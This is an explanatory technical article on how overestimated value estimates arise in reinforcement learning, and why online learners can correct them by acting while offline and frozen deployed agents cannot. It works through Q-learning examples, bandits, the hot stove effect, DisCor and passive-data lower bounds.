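# Self-correction of overestimated values in online reinforcement learning, and its absence in frozen deployed agents

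## Online, offline and frozen agents and their value estimates

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do from a numerical reward instead of from examples of correct behaviour. The agent acts, the environment changes and returns a reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. Many agents estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. Some of these estimates are too high, and an agent that follows them will seek out the situations it overvalues. An online agent, which still acts and learns, can correct these estimates using the results of its own actions. An offline agent learns only from old records, so it has no such results. A frozen agent, whose developers stopped its learning before releasing it, gets the results but cannot learn from them.

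### Rewards, returns and the Q-learning update

At each step, a robot that carries medicines around a hospital is in a state $s$ (its position and battery charge), takes an action $a$ (a turn into one corridor or another), receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. Its designers might set the reward at +10 for a delivery and −1 for every other step. Theorists model this as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

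The agent's aim is to maximise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, each further step of delay reduces a reward's worth by a tenth. A policy, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Actions with the same immediate reward can have different Q-values. For example, entering either of two corridors may give a reward of −1, while only one of them leads to the ward.

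The agent has only estimates of the true Q-values, written $Q(s,a)$, and an overestimate is one that lies above the true value. *ROAD* (2026), a paper on agents that continue learning after offline training, defines overestimation bias as the estimated value minus the true value, averaged over the actions that the policy built on those estimates would choose. The choice of actions matters because overestimating an action that still ranks below another does not affect a policy that always takes the top-ranked action.

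Q-learning is the standard way to improve the estimates. After each step the agent moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose the robot's estimate for a corridor is 5, with $\alpha$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9. It takes the corridor, receives a reward of −1 and reaches the ward door, where its highest estimate is 10. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the estimate for the corridor rises by 0.1 × (8 − 5) to 5.3.

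That 10 is an estimate. Training one value estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn after every step instead of waiting for the delivery, but it also spreads errors from one estimate to another. If the best action at the ward door is really worth 5, the target should have been 3.5 and the estimate for the corridor should have fallen to 4.85. On later trips, the same update carries part of the error back to the junction before the corridor, then to the junction before that.

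Tabular Q-learning, which stores one value for each state-action pair, converges to the true optimal values if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and every pair keeps being updated. Offline learners and frozen agents do not meet the second condition, for different reasons.

### Networks, replay buffers, actors and critics

A table cannot list every camera image or set of joint angles, so designers replace it with a neural network $Q_\theta$ and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from screen images, works this way. It computes its targets with a second copy of the network that changes more slowly, so that the targets do not shift at every step.

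In a table, the entry for an untried state-action pair keeps its initial value. A network computes a value for any pair, and when the pair is unlike anything in the data, that value is a by-product of fitting other cases. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* that such values will sometimes be arbitrarily high, and that pairs which appear only rarely in the data have the same problem.

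Bootstrapping can then amplify the error. Because networks are smooth, an update that raises the estimate for one pair also raises the estimates for similar pairs, and one of those may be used to compute the target. Suppose an update raises $Q(s,a)$ by $\Delta$ and, as a side effect, $Q(s',a')$ by $\kappa\Delta$. The gap between target and estimate changes by $(\gamma\kappa - 1)\Delta$. If $\gamma\kappa$ is below 1, the gap shrinks. If it is above 1, every update widens the gap, and the estimates grow without limit unless data about $(s',a')$ itself hold them down. Gulcehre and colleagues describe this loop and prove that ordinary gradient descent can diverge through it.

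DQN and related algorithms store each transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so they can learn from the same transition more than once. They also explore, usually by taking a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Because the buffer fills with the agent's own recent behaviour, its contents stay close to what the current policy does.

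This closeness is easy to overlook because Q-learning is in principle off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from data that a different policy generated (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, argued that the deep versions work largely because their data are nearly on-policy, and showed in experiments that they fail on data with little relation to the current policy.

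When actions are continuous, like the torques of a robot arm, the agent cannot compare every action to find the one with the highest estimated value. Designers therefore use two networks: a critic, $Q_\theta$, that estimates values, and an actor, $\pi_\phi$, that takes a state and outputs an action. Training adjusts the actor's parameters $\phi$ to increase $Q_\theta(s,\pi_\phi(s))$ over the states in the buffer, so the actor learns to approximate the action the critic rates highest. This moves the actor toward actions the critic overestimates as strongly as toward actions whose high estimates are correct.

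### Extrapolation error and the bias of the maximum

Fujimoto and colleagues used the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that a learner assigns to state-action pairs its data do not cover. The error enters through the target when the policy picks an action $a'$ that the dataset rarely or never contains in state $s'$. They traced it to three causes.

- *Absent data.* The log has no record of the pair, so its estimate depends on how much similar data there is and how well the network generalises from it. Without enough data nearby, the estimate can be wrong by any amount.
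- *Model bias.* The log contains the pair but too few examples of what followed. If the hospital's service lift jams one time in three and the log holds two rides, both smooth, then in the log's version of the hospital the lift never jams.
- *Training mismatch.* The data may be sufficient, but training samples them uniformly, so the network fits best what the log contains most of. A policy that favours some rare corner of the log relies on the estimates that got the least attention in training.

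For a small world with a table of values they could write the error down exactly. Let $p$ be the true transition probabilities and $p_B$ the frequencies in the batch of data $B$. The error is the true value minus the value computed from the batch, $\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_B(s,a)$, and it obeys a recursion of the same form as the value itself:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p(s'|s,a) - p_B(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q^\pi_B(s',a')\Big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a')$$

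The first term is the local error, which is the gap between the log's transition probabilities and the true ones, weighted by the estimated value of the next states. The second is the discounted error at those next states. For a state-action pair missing from the log, the construction ends the episode immediately and gives the table's initial value as the reward, which is the tabular form of absent data. The formula has no term for training mismatch, which arises only when a network must share its capacity among cases. An overestimate makes $\epsilon$ negative here but counts as positive in *ROAD*.

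Reweighting the data does not remove the problem. It can make rare transitions count for more, but as Fujimoto and colleagues and *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) both observe, it cannot help with transitions missing from the data.

Extrapolation error can make value estimates too high or too low. The upward bias comes from taking the maximum over actions, which overestimates value even with perfect coverage. If a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate will average about 1.5. Q-learning uses that largest estimate in its target. The bias shrinks with experience, falling to about 0.15 if each estimate averages a hundred trials instead of one. Another remedy is to keep two independent estimates for each action, choose the action with one set and read its value from the other.

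Neither cure works for an action missing from the log. Going through the same log a hundred times adds no trial of the service lift, and a second network trained on that log has no data on the lift either. Extrapolation error can also occur when no maximum is taken. Evaluating a fixed policy, with no improvement step, produces it whenever that policy takes actions outside the data.

In practice the two usually occur together. Value estimates for unfamiliar actions can be too high or too low, and taking the maximum selects those that are too high. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as a persistent overestimation bias. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that the logged actions in the datasets it examines had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible. The actions with the highest estimated value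 were almost always at the very edge of the feasible range, where there were no data to constrain the critic.

### Three kinds of agent

What can happen to a wrong value estimate depends on whether the agent's own actions produce new data and whether its parameters change in response.

An online learner acts, records what happened and updates itself, so it tends to try the actions it overvalues and find out that they are worse than estimated. An offline learner also updates its parameters, often millions of times, but on a fixed dataset. As *SMAC* (2026) formulates it, offline reinforcement learning gives the learner a dataset of transitions and prohibits direct interaction with the environment. When computing training targets, the learner's policy may still choose actions that are not in the dataset. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the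 resulting errors accumulate from update to update, with no new state-action pairs or rewards to correct them. Most offline methods therefore either keep the policy close to the data or deliberately lower the value estimates for unfamiliar actions.

Unlike an offline agent, a frozen agent acts in the world. Somebody could record the results of its actions, but its parameters do not change after release.

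"Offline" describes how an agent learned, and "frozen" describes how people use it. An agent can be either one without the other, or both.

| | Goes on learning in use | Frozen in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained online** | An online learner throughout, such as a recommender that updates on every click | A game-playing agent that learned by playing and then shipped with fixed parameters |
| **Trained offline** | Offline-to-online fine-tuning: a policy learned from logs that then acts and keeps updating | A treatment policy learned from hospital records and then applied unchanged |

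The distinction between frozen and online agents is less sharp than the table suggests. A developer may log what a frozen agent does, train a successor on the logs and release the successor instead. Each released version is frozen, but the series of versions is a kind of online learner with weeks or months between action and update. How well this corrects overestimated values depends on whether the logs record outcomes and whether the training uses them.

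### What a frozen agent carries at run time

"The frozen agent overvalues this situation" can mean quite different things, depending on which parts of the trained system its developers put into service.

Some agents keep a critic after deployment and maximise over it at every step. A released DQN, for example, estimates the value of each available action and takes the highest. Any inflated estimate remains in the running system, and the agent makes the same choice each time the same state recurs, whatever happened last time. Gulcehre and colleagues built an agent that shows how much can depend on this maximisation. Their method learns the value of the policy that produced the log, using the next logged action in each target instead of a maximum. No unseen action enters the targets, so overestimates of such actions cannot spread through them. The agent maximises only at deployment. They acknowledge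 that even this single step involves extrapolation, so they add a training penalty that pushes the estimates of other actions below those of the logged actions, especially in episodes that went well.

Developers usually deploy an actor-critic agent without its critic, which they need only for training. The deployed agent computes no value estimates, so it cannot overestimate them. However, the critic shaped its policy, which retains any errors that came from the critic's overestimates. The actor also has its own generalisation problem, because it is a network too and will output some action even in states unlike any in its training.

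Other agents combine a policy with search. A Go program, for example, looks ahead through possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches with a value network and backs those scores up to the current move. The search can correct a bad first estimate without changing any parameters, provided that the program's model of the game is right and the value network accurately scores the positions at the end of the search. The correction lasts for one decision, or at most one game. In a later game, the network produces the same first estimate for the same position, and the search has to correct it again.

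An agent with fixed parameters can still react to a worse-than-expected result if it has a memory of the current episode, because the result becomes part of its input. If the hospital robot has such a memory and learned to use it in training, it may avoid a jammed lift for the rest of the afternoon. Once the memory clears, the robot is as likely to take the lift as it was that morning.

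## How acting on an overestimate corrects it, and when it fails to

Gulcehre and colleagues call it self-correction when an online learner loses its overestimates by acting on them. When an overestimate makes an action look best, the agent takes it, receives the true reward, and lowers its estimate towards that reward. It repeats the action until the estimate falls below that of some alternative, then switches. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) similarly write in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* that an online learner lowers the value of a region it finds less promising than it looked, and rarely or never goes back.

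### Four bad trips

Suppose that in state $s$ an agent can "stop", which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, or "go", which gives no reward and leads to state $s'$. At $s'$, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and action $b$ gives 0, and both end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, going is worth at most 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent should stop.

The agent has the right estimates for stopping (2) and for $a$ (1), but it has never tried $b$, and its estimate for $b$ is 5. Bootstrapping has already carried the error back to $s$, where the estimate for "go" is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

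The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and it learns by Q-learning with a step size of 0.5. It updates its estimate at $s$ as soon as it arrives in $s'$, and its estimate at $s'$ when it receives the reward there.

| Trip | Estimate for "go" at the start | Target for "go" | Estimate for "go" afterwards | Action at $s'$ | Reward | Estimate for $b$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
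| 1 | 4.5 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 4.5 | $b$ | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 | 3.375 | $b$ | 0 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 | 2.25 | $b$ | 0 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.575 | $a$ | 1 | 0.625 |

On its fifth visit to $s$, the agent values going at 1.575 and stopping at 2, so it stops, and it will stop on every later visit too.

On the first trip, the agent updates its estimate for "go" at $s$, but the estimate doesn't change because the target contains the wrong value for $b$. The correction starts at $s'$ and reaches $s$ one trip later. An agent that waited until the end of each episode and updated $s'$ before $s$ would need only three trips.

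The correction also stops before it is complete. The estimates end at 1.575 for "go" (true value 0.9) and 0.625 for $b$ (true value 0). The agent does not lower them further because it no longer chooses "go". These errors do no harm while "stop" still ranks first. If the reward for stopping later fell to 1, the agent would learn this and start choosing "go" again, and the correction would resume.

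The four trips had discounted returns of 0, 0, 0 and 0.9, while stopping would have returned 2 each time. The agent therefore lost a total of 7.1 in discounted return while learning that "go" was a mistake.

An offline learner might start with the same estimates and a log in which an earlier agent visited $s'$ hundreds of times and always chose $a$. Each time the learner replays the move from $s$ to $s'$, it computes the target 0.9 × max(1, 5) = 4.5. Its estimate is already 4.5, so the training error on this move is zero and does not reveal the overestimate. This is what happens when the values are stored in a table. With a neural network, generalisation between similar state-action pairs can push the estimates even higher.

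A frozen agent with these estimates goes to $s'$, chooses $b$, receives 0, and does the same in every later episode because it never updates its estimates. After 100 episodes it has lost 200 in reward. If its developers had let it make four more trips before they fixed its parameters, it would have stopped at $s$ every time.

### Why underestimates last

The correction works in only one direction, which is easiest to see in a bandit problem. A bandit has a single state, and each action, or arm, gives its reward immediately, so there is no bootstrapping.

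Suppose arm A truly pays 0.4 but the agent's estimate for it is 0.9, while the agent correctly values arm B at 0.5. A greedy agent, meaning one that always takes the arm with the highest estimate, pulls A. With a step size of 0.1, each pull removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after $n$ pulls the estimate is

$$Q_n = 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9^n.$$

After 15 pulls the estimate is 0.503. After 16 it is 0.493, and the agent switches to B. Each pull gave 0.1 less reward than B would have, so the agent lost 1.6 in all.

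An error of the same size in the other direction is not corrected. Suppose arm A truly pays 0.9 but the agent estimates it at 0.4, and B is still worth 0.5. The greedy agent pulls B, learns that it pays 0.5, and keeps pulling it. It loses 0.4 in every round and never discovers its error. By the fifth round, it has lost more than it did in total from the overestimate.

Random exploration helps correct an underestimate. If the agent picks an arm at random in a tenth of the rounds, it pulls A about once in twenty rounds. Three pulls would raise A's estimate from 0.4 to 0.45, then 0.495, then 0.536, which is higher than the other arm's. The agent therefore needs about 60 rounds, compared with 16 for a greedy agent with the opposite error.

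Correction also takes longer when the wrong estimate is based on more evidence. Many bandit programs average all rewards from an arm instead of using a fixed step size. If the 0.9 is the average of ten lucky pulls of an arm worth 0.4, the agent needs 41 more pulls before the average drops below 0.5. With these values, it needs a little over four new pulls for every old one.

### Optimism as a deliberate overestimate

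Designers use this asymmetry. Because an agent finds and corrects its overestimates by acting on them, they set its initial value estimates too high for anything it has rarely tried. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods add a bonus to each arm's average, and the bonus shrinks as the agent gathers trials of that arm. In the standard version for rewards between 0 and 1, the agent pulls the arm with the largest value of

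$$\bar{x}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_k}},$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_k$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls. Take an undervalued arm with an average of 0.4 from 10 pulls, and a rival with an average of 0.5 from 90. The undervalued arm scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36 and the rival 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82. The agent pulls the undervalued arm, and if it truly pays 0.9 the average will soon show it.

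R-max applies the same idea to problems with many states. The agent assumes that any state-action pair it has tried fewer than a set number of times leads to the maximum reward forever, and plans accordingly. Either it keeps to familiar pairs and gets close to the best possible return, or it reaches an unfamiliar pair and learns something. The second outcome can happen only a limited number of times because the number of pairs is finite. In the two-state example, with a maximum reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, R-max would have deliberately given $b$ a value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, far higher than 5. The agent would then have tried $b$ the set number of times and recorded that it gives no reward.

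Optimism suits only an agent that will go on to act and learn, so an offline learner should avoid overestimating the values of untried state-action pairs.

### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March described the same asymmetry in people and organisations in 2001. They named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one. People who have a bad first experience with something tend to avoid it, so they don't find out whether that experience was typical.

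Complete avoidance is not necessary for the effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it is enough for a learner to take fewer samples after a bad start. In his illustration a learner draws $k$ payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If their average is positive the learner draws $h$ more, and if it is negative only $l$ more. The average of all the payoffs then has the expected value

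$$-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right).$$

Suppose a learner takes $k$ = 2 draws, then $h$ = 10 more if their average is positive or $l$ = 1 more if it is negative. With $\sigma$ = 1 and a true mean of 0, its expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end with a negative average. The learner correctly takes the mean of every draw, but the result is biased because a negative first average is diluted by fewer later draws. Ten further draws bring a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one further draw brings a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3.

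Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, which starts from a correct prior belief and takes the sample size into account. The final beliefs of such learners are unbiased on average. But when the payoffs and the prior are both normal, more than half of the learners finish with a belief below the prior mean, and a minority with strongly positive beliefs balances them.

Statisticians meet the problem when they analyse data collected by an adaptive procedure, such as a clinical trial that moves patients towards the treatments that look best. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the sample average of every option is on average at or below its true mean if the procedure meets two conditions. First, if the procedure picks an option when that option's average is low, it would also pick it if the average were higher, other things being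 equal. Second, when the procedure does not pick an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks. Greedy selection and common UCB methods meet both conditions.

Their smallest example uses two arms that pay 1 or 0. The greedy procedure pulls each arm once, then pulls the one that paid more again, or the first arm if they tie. The bias of the first arm's average is then $-\frac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the arms' true probabilities of paying. If both are 0.5, the expected value of the first arm's average is 0.4375.

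How long the bias lasts depends on the method. In simulations with three arms of true mean 2, 1.5 and 1, Nie and colleagues found that a UCB method quickly removed the bias for the best arm. Under greedy selection, that bias levelled off below zero, because a greedy learner can get stuck on an inferior arm after a few unlucky draws from the best one. The inferior arms could stay undervalued under either method. The 2019 paper *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* also reports negative bias for greedy selection, UCB and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. In its simulations with three arms and 200 rounds, all the averages were too low.

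This result holds when the experimenter fixes the number of rounds in advance. Denrell proves that the bias changes sign if the learner takes fewer samples after a good start than after a bad one. An experimenter who ends a trial as soon as an option looks good does this, and so tends to overestimate the option's value.

These findings are compatible with the upward bias of the maximum in Q-learning because they concern a different quantity. Each arm's sample mean can be too low on average while the largest of the sample means is too high. A bandit learner uses the largest mean only to choose its next arm, and the next reward tests that estimate. In Q-learning, the largest estimate also enters the target for an earlier state. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the upward bias affects even a DQN that collects its own data, and Double DQN, the usual remedy, only partly removes it.

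### Errors that visits do not correct

The main objection to relying on self-correction concerns these targets. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, accept that the loop works in a bandit, where the learner collects precisely the data it needs because it tries the actions it overrates and observes their actual rewards. They call this "corrective feedback" and argue that Q-learning and actor-critic methods often do not get it, even when they collect their own data. If the error lies in the target, training more often on the same transition does not remove it. This happened on the first trip in the two-state example, but there the agent went on to $b$ and reached the source of the error a moment later. On a longer route, the source can be much harder to reach.

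Their example is a tree of seven states. The root has two children, each child has two of its own, and the agent moves left or right at each level until it reaches one of the four leaves. An action there gives a reward and ends the episode. Only the leaves have targets made of real rewards, and the states above them learn from estimates. Every episode passes through the root but only one leaf, so an agent that moved at random would train on the root four times as often as on any one leaf. The estimates high in the tree therefore get most of the training while their targets are still wrong.

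The learner in this example also cannot tell apart states within each of two groups, so updating one state changes the estimates of the others in its group. An update higher in the tree that aims at a wrong target can therefore spoil a correct value at a leaf. The process does not converge in this example, but if the learner starts training at the leaves and works up to the root, it converges in a few rounds.

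A greedy agent with a table of values in a world without chance follows its own overestimate to its source, because the action that inflated the target is the one it takes next. Shared parameters, as in the tree, can break this connection, and so can chance. Suppose a corridor leads the hospital robot to a loading bay once in fifty trips, and the robot overvalues the bay by 100. This error adds about 0.9 × 100/50 = 1.8 to the estimated value of the corridor. If that is enough to make the corridor look best, the robot will take it about fifty times on average before it reaches the bay once.

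To measure whether a learner corrects its errors, Kumar and colleagues define the value error after round $k$ of training as

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_k}}\big[\,|Q_k - Q^*|\,\big].$$

Here $Q^*$ is the true value of each state-action pair under the best possible policy, and $d^{\pi_k}$ is the distribution of pairs that the current policy visits. If a learner benefits from corrective feedback, $\mathcal{E}_k$ should fall steadily. The measure does not count errors at pairs the agent no longer visits. In the two-state example, it drops to zero once the agent always stops at $s$, although the estimates for "go" and $b$ are still too high. Because it uses absolute errors, it also does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

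### How strong the evidence for the objection is

Kumar and colleagues support the tree example with a theorem. It covers trees with $2^H$ states, where $H$ is the depth, in which one action at one leaf gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. The learner estimates values as a weighted sum of features that can express the true values almost perfectly. Kumar and colleagues state that Q-learning then needs at least on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ rounds to converge, if it converges at all, whether it trains on the current policy's data or on a replay buffer. The learner has every transition available, so the slow convergence does not come from poor exploration or from missing data, which is the source of the lower bounds for fixed datasets.

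In the proof, the chance of reaching the rewarded leaf shrinks with every level of the tree, so each round of training gives that leaf very little weight and changes the estimates only slightly. For $\gamma$ = 0.99, a depth of 1,000 and a policy that takes each action at least 1% of the time, Kumar and colleagues put the number of rounds needed at about a billion.

This theorem is weaker than it looks. The bound grows quickly with depth but starts very small. A tree of depth 10 has about a thousand states, and $0.99^{-10}$ is only 1.1. A tree of depth 1,000 would have around $10^{301}$ states. The proof in the 2020 preprint also has a problem. It uses one over the size of a matrix as an upper bound on the size of the matrix's inverse, but this is a lower bound. The same step would apply to a learner with a separate table entry for each state-action pair, for which the conclusion is false.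 That learner fits the rewarded leaf exactly in one round, however rarely the policy visits it, and has the whole tree right after about $H$ rounds. The rate is therefore doubtful, but the seven-state example and the experiments do not depend on it.

Kumar and colleagues run their experiments in grid worlds of 16 by 16 cells, small enough that they can compare every estimate with the true value. They call these tests "tabular", but the term refers only to the worlds, since the value function is a small neural network. They train the network on every transition in the world and imitate different ways of collecting data by changing the weight of each transition. Any failures are therefore not due to missing data.

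One test compared a learner trained on true values with one trained on bootstrapped targets. Each round, it measured the correlation between how often the policy visited a state and how much the error there grew. For the learner trained on true values, the correlation was negative until the learner converged at about round 25, meaning that error tended to fall where the policy went most. It then hovered around zero. For the bootstrapped learner, the correlation was positive for long stretches, so error tended to grow where the policy went most. Because the correlation is calculated across all states, it does not identify the states in which visits increased the error.

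They report three consequences, each illustrated with a different grid world.

- When the learner trained on the current policy's distribution, the value error fell fast at first and then settled well above zero. The network was capable of representing the correct values, so the learner had converged to a poor solution that it could have avoided.
- With a replay buffer, convergence to a poor solution was less common, but the value error jumped up several times during training and the return dropped with it. This happened even after the policy had come close to the best possible return.
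- When rewards were sparse, the learner with a replay buffer failed to learn the task, and its value error often rose sharply.

These results show that a learner that collects its own data may still not correct its overestimates when the targets are bootstrapped. The learners in these tests had the rewards that would have corrected them, but the way training passed the correction from one estimate to the next failed.

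### Training first where the targets are right

The remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose leaves the agent's behaviour alone and changes how much each stored transition counts in training. Ideally, they derive, a transition should count for most when the gap between estimate and target is large and closing it would bring the estimate near the true value. The learner does not know the true values, so their algorithm, DisCor (short for "distribution correction"), trains a second network, $\Delta$, to estimate how much error has accumulated at each state-action pair. A transition then gets the weight

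$$w(s,a) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma\,[P^{\pi}\Delta](s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

The term $[P^{\pi}\Delta](s,a)$ is the estimated error at the next state and action, averaged over where the agent may end up, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. In the two-state example, suppose $\Delta$ correctly gives an error of 5 for the estimate of $b$, and $\tau$ is 5. The move from $s$ to $s'$ then has a relative weight of $e^{-0.9}$, or 0.41. Action $b$ ends the episode and has an exact target, so its weight is 1. Training concentrates on $b$ first, and the estimate for "go" is corrected once its target is reliable.

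Prioritised replay, an older and better-known scheme, trains most often on transitions with the largest gap between estimate and target. When the target is wrong, the agent therefore trains most on a wrong answer. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, prioritised replay did badly in environments with sparse rewards and on simulated robot tasks.

DisCor helped most on hard problems. On a benchmark in which one policy must learn ten robot-arm tasks at once, its success rate was 50% higher than that of soft actor-critic, a standard actor-critic algorithm. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven of the ten tasks and soft actor-critic on three. On ordinary locomotion benchmarks, which soft actor-critic already solves, the two methods performed about equally, though soft actor-critic did better on Ant.

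Later researchers have mostly accepted the diagnosis but criticised the proposed solution. *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) points out that more accurate values do not always give a better policy sooner. Its example is a chain of five states, the last of which ends the episode. At each of the first three, the agent can turn left, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, or turn right, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to the next state. The best policy turns right three times and then leaves the fourth state, for a total reward of 5. The targets for turning left are exact from the start, so DisCor concentrates on them, although the learner needs good values for turning right. DisCor's estimates were closer to the true values than those of plain value iteration, but it needed more rounds to converge.

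Their own analysis keeps the accuracy of the estimate as one reason to give a transition more weight, and adds a second, which they say DisCor left out: how often the current policy visits the pair. Their measurements also support the idea that errors build up with distance from real rewards. In a grid world with a DQN, the targets were most accurate in the states closest to the end of the episode. DisCor's extra network learned slowly in the grid world, and a simpler estimate based on the number of steps left in the episode gave more accurate values. On simulated robot tasks, they confirmed that DisCor beat soft actor-critic, and one of their own methods beat DisCor.

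Hong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Topological Experience Replay*, address the same problem by changing the order of updates. Their method links the stored transitions into a graph and trains backwards from the states where episodes end, so that each estimate is updated after the estimates it depends on. They agree that a poor order produces useless or wrong updates, but say that DisCor's cautious weights slow learning. They also warn against compensating for slow learning with more updates per new observation. Too many updates on the same data make a neural network overfit and overestimate values, so an online learner that updates often but rarely acts starts to behave like an offline one.

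### What self-correction needs

An agent can correct its overestimates only if it still updates its estimates, so a frozen agent cannot. Self-correction also depends on five other conditions.

1. The agent must visit the state it overvalues. An overestimate makes this more likely, since it draws the agent in, but the source of the error may lie in a place that the agent reaches only by rare chance. An offline learner makes no visits during training, whatever its estimates are.

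2. The agent must observe the outcome. If the hospital robot gets its +10 for leaving medicine at the ward door, and nobody records that the nurses found it a day late, every further trip will confirm the wrong value. The same is true if the consequence arrives after the episode has ended, or falls on someone whose experience does not enter the reward.

3. The target must be sound. It is sound when it consists of real reward or when the estimates inside it are already right. Designers can reduce the share of estimates by summing the actual rewards of several steps before they bootstrap. With a discount factor of 0.9 and three steps, the estimate at the end counts for 0.73 of its value instead of 0.9. This does not always help: when Kumar and colleagues added three-step targets to DisCor, its score on the Atari game Pong rose from 17 to 19, and its score on Breakout fell from 175 to 47.

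4. The update must generalise properly, so that lowering one estimate does not raise another that is already too high. The loop in which a raised estimate raises its own target is one way this goes wrong. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes it for networks with a separate output for each action, where the values of the same action in similar states rise together. If the estimates for one state and the next rose in lockstep, a single transition with reward $r$ would push them to $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, even if the agent could collect the reward only once. The paper notes that repeated training on one transition inflates the estimates only up to a finite limit.

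5. The agent must survive the visit, and its owners must be able to afford it. The two-state agent needed four bad trips, and even agents that resume learning after offline training often perform worse before they improve. A robot that overvalues a short cut down a flight of stairs would need only one trip to get the evidence, but the fall might destroy it before it could use what it had learned. In a simulator the program puts the robot back at the top of the stairs and training continues.

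## Proofs about learning from data the agent did not choose

Theorists compare passive and active learners on a class of decision problems when the learner doesn't know which problem it faces. A passive learner gets data collected under a plan fixed in advance. An active learner sees each result before it chooses its next action. A formal separation is a proof that every passive learner needs exponentially more data than some active learner to do well on every problem in the class. The proof concerns the hardest problems, so a passive learner may still do well on the others.

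### The problem that a log implies

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning with a table, when trained only on a log, converges to the optimal values of the decision problem used in their formula for extrapolation error. In that problem, the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the log, and taking an action missing from the log ends the episode with a reward equal to that action's initial value in the table.

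Drawing transitions at random from the log is equivalent to acting in an environment where transitions occur at the log's frequencies, so the ordinary convergence theorem applies to every state-action pair in the log. Pairs missing from the log never get an update, so they keep their initial values.

Suppose the log in the two-state example contains "stop", "go" and $a$ but not $b$, and the initial value of $b$ is 5. In the problem that this log implies, $b$ has a true value of 5. The best policy in that problem is to go and take $b$, which is worth 4.5, and more training only brings the learner closer to that policy. If the table had started at 0, the learner would have correctly learned from the same log to stop at $s$.

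Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a restriction on the learner removes this dependence when the environment is deterministic. When computing its targets, the learner takes the maximum only over actions that the log contains for the next state. If every state reached in the log either has its own entries or ends the episode, the learner finds the best policy that takes only logged actions. This policy does at least as well as the one that produced the log, from any state in the log. In the example, the restricted learner values "go" at 0.9 and stops.

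The guarantee is weaker when transitions are random. One record of each transition is enough in a deterministic environment, but estimating probabilities exactly may take infinitely many. If the log contains only two rides on the service lift, both without a jam, the restricted learner still treats the lift as one that never jams.

### A combination lock

A better log might seem to solve the problem. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data a passive learner needs when somebody picks the best possible logging policy, but has to pick it before seeing the environment. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, they proved that coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best return takes on the order of at least

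$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

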